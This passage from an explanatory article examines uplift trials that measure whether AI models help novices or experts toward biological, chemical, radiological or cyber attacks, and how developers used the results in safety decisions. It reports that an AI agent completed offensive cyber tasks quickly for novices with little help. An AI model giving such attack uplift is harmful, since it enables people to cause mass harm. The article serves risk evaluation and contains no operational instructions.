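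Nobody knows how large these errors are, so we can't assume they cancel out. In his note for METR, Righetti writes that researchers don't yet know whether trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect of AI in biology.

Role-play can reduce some of the differences between participants and real attackers. Amazon researchers gave participants a target, a limited budget and a one-page biography of a fictional attacker. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends starting with a description of the attacker, their motives and their resources, then using it to choose the equipment and the measure of success. Role-play makes the task more realistic, but it can't give participants the attacker's intentions or fears.

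Companies also have some evidence about real attackers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 and assesses how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of each operation. The attackers had real motives and took real risks. However, nobody observed the same attackers working without AI, so the uplift is the company's estimate. The cases also include only people the company caught, who may be less careful or less skilled than those it did not catch.

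### Novices or experts?

Some critics think that trials with novices study the wrong people. They argue that experts will benefit from a better model long before novices do, because experts know what to ask and can recognise a good answer. If companies wait until novices succeed, they may keep releasing models that experts can already use to cause harm.

Critics also point to past attacks. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001. On this view, the greatest concern is people with some training who can't get past one or two difficult steps. A model could help them a great deal even if it didn't enable a beginner to complete the whole task.

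Defenders of novice trials reply that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose a country has 1,500 people without a biology doctorate for every person with one, and malicious intent is equally rare in both groups. An expert would then have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose the same total risk. That is possible if a novice's chance of success is close to zero, but then it is important to find out whether a model raises it.

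Righetti gives further reasons for running trials with novices. The laboratory trial directly tested one important route to harm and set a baseline for novices without AI. Its results led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. He thinks the trial is informative about other threats too, because models' scores on tests in different fields tend to rise together. But he doesn't claim that novice trials are enough, and he wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now.

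The evidence that experts benefit first is mixed. Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge Claude Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans. That supports the critics. But several experts who tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, thought it helped most where the user knew least. One of them pointed out that people may not notice errors outside their own field.

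Part of the disagreement is about what counts as help. A model may let an expert finish a task sooner, or let a novice do it for the first time. Trials that measure speed will tend to find the benefit to experts, while trials that measure completion will tend to find the benefit to novices. For misuse, helping novices increases the number of people who could cause harm, while helping experts makes people who already pose a threat more productive.

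Trials with experts are harder to run than trials with novices. Righetti writes that expert teams are harder to recruit, and that success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. Research that could also help an attacker requires closer oversight. Experts also differ greatly from one another, which makes estimates from small randomised trials imprecise.

To reduce this last problem, researchers can have each expert work both with and without the model, or match people before randomising them. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a trial in which 40 participants looked for security weaknesses in a test network. Researchers paired them mainly by professional experience and secondarily by experience with language models, then randomly gave one person in each pair an AI coding agent. The agent working alone never got into any of the network's internal machines,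 so human skill could still make a difference.

Trials with novices and trials with experts cannot replace each other. Applying a novice result to experts means guessing the uplift of a group the study did not include. People with partial training are the most useful group to add, because both sides of the dispute have reason to worry about them and they are easier to find than leading specialists.

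### How have safety reports used these trials?

In July 2025, companies' safety reports still rarely included trials with people. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) looked at seven developers and found such a trial only at Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. Anthropic introduced stricter protections when it released Claude Opus 4 that year, explaining that better results on its evaluations meant it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons.

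Three trials from 2026 show how differently organisations use the results:

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, unreleased model | 527 non-experts | Internet search | Uplift above the threshold in one of four fields | More safeguards, then a new test |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | 28 PhD-level biologists | Internet only, or an older model | Fewer critical errors, but too many to meet the preset benchmark | Strong protections anyway |
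| RAND for UK AISI, several models | 157 people below expert level | No AI | Mostly no significant uplift | Recommendations, not a release decision |

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the Amazon trial, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Participants in the first three fields had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the subject. One group wrote a plan with the model, and a second wrote one with only a search engine. A third group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had contributed to.

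Amazon counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and was at least 10% of the scale. Both the new plans and the revised ones had to meet this standard, and only the radiological plans did. After Amazon trained the model not to give that kind of help and updated its content filter, the new version no longer exceeded the thresholds.

Experts rated 69% of the chemical plans written with the model as at least equal to expert instruction, but the trial found no material uplift in that field. Good plans alone therefore don't show uplift, because people may write plans of similar quality with a search engine.

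This rule protects better against false alarms than against missed dangers. Suppose scores from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2 points, 45 people have the model, 90 don't, and the researchers make 20 comparisons. A true uplift of 1 point, exactly at the threshold, would be statistically significant only about 40% of the time, and it would also have to appear in the revised plans. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement in the revised plans may come from a second day of work. Amazon added safeguards where results came close to the threshold, which reduces the danger when a result narrowly misses it.

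The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial in which biologists had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, and the ten using the older Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6. Mythos Preview users also did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet. No participant produced a complete protocol. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 errors would be notable, and no group achieved that.

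Anthropic applied strong protections despite the disappointing trial result. Its policy has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to produce known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for help with new and far more destructive weapons. Anthropic considered it hard to be confident about the first threshold and acted as if the model might have crossed it. It judged the model to be below the second, partly because experts found the model's strategic judgement weak.

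By September, Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos 5.1 relied heavily on experts' ratings. The company says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. Two chemistry experts rated the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero for usefulness. With three raters, replacing one could change the overall impression. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model is probably still below the higher threshold. But it criticises the company for relying on what may have been fewer than ten experts and for not having a third party check the conclusion.

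The UK AISI commissioned the third trial from RAND, which ran it between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had AI models from that period, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Aguirre and colleagues found that most effects on whether people completed a whole attack were not statistically significant. Novices who finished a task did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not significant either. The speed comparison also leaves out everyone who failed, so it loses some of the benefit of random assignment. If AI enabled some slower people to finish, their times would make AI look less useful. The report recommends that regulators require developers to disclose how much their models could help attackers.

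### From no significant effect to no risk?

A study can find no significant uplift because the model doesn't help, because the study is too small, or because the task is unsuitable. The confidence interval is therefore more informative than whether the result was significant. To support a claim that uplift is below 5 points, the whole interval must lie below 5, so an interval from −10 to 15 would not be enough. In the laboratory trial, the interval ruled out a very large gain but not a doubling of a low success rate.

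A trial can miss uplift if its tasks are too hard or too easy. In the UK AISI trial, hardly anyone completed the harder tasks. By contrast, people with only the internet did surprisingly well in a small laboratory study that Anthropic described in September 2025. The company found no uplift, according to a quotation on AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects evidence about AI. Neither result is much evidence about uplift on tasks of medium difficulty.

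The result can also go out of date quickly. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the UK AISI trial's tasks to Claude Code, an AI agent, running models available in April 2026. It solved each task in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple instructions that required no real knowledge of cybersecurity. A person stepped in only when a process got stuck. Months earlier, people using 2025 chatbots had almost never completed the harder tasks.

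This follow-up had no novice participants or comparison group, so it didn't estimate uplift directly. But people in the original trial could rarely do these tasks alone, and the agent needed so little help that most people able to install it could probably succeed. The systems under attack had no active defenders, and defenders can use AI too, so the success rate may not apply to a well-protected company.

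Even an accurate estimate of uplift covers only part of the risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) breaks the risk down into the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. In simplified form:

Expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

A typical trial measures only the chance of success, because the researchers decide who tries and how often. If a model doubles the number of people who attempt an attack but leaves their chance of success unchanged, expected harm doubles but the trial shows no uplift. AI encouraged novices early in the UK AISI trial, which suggests that this could happen in practice. Conversely, a large uplift may add little risk if almost nobody wants to carry out that kind of attack or can obtain the materials.

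When a single success could be catastrophic, small changes in a low success rate matter a great deal. Suppose 500 people attempt something over several years, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 39%. If a model raises each person's chance to 0.3%, the chance of at least one success rises to 78%. A trial with 75 people in each group would record no successes about 74% of the time, and in those cases the measured average uplift would be zero.

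Evaluators can allow for this by basing their rule on the best results rather than the average. In a separate trial of Claude Mythos Preview, ten biologists tried to devise a plan for a catastrophic biological attack. Anthropic decided that even one plan would be notable if graders judged that the model had substantially improved it, that it could credibly work and that it went beyond what earlier models had enabled. No plan met this standard. But with only ten participants, the trial could easily have missed a rare person capable of producing such a plan.
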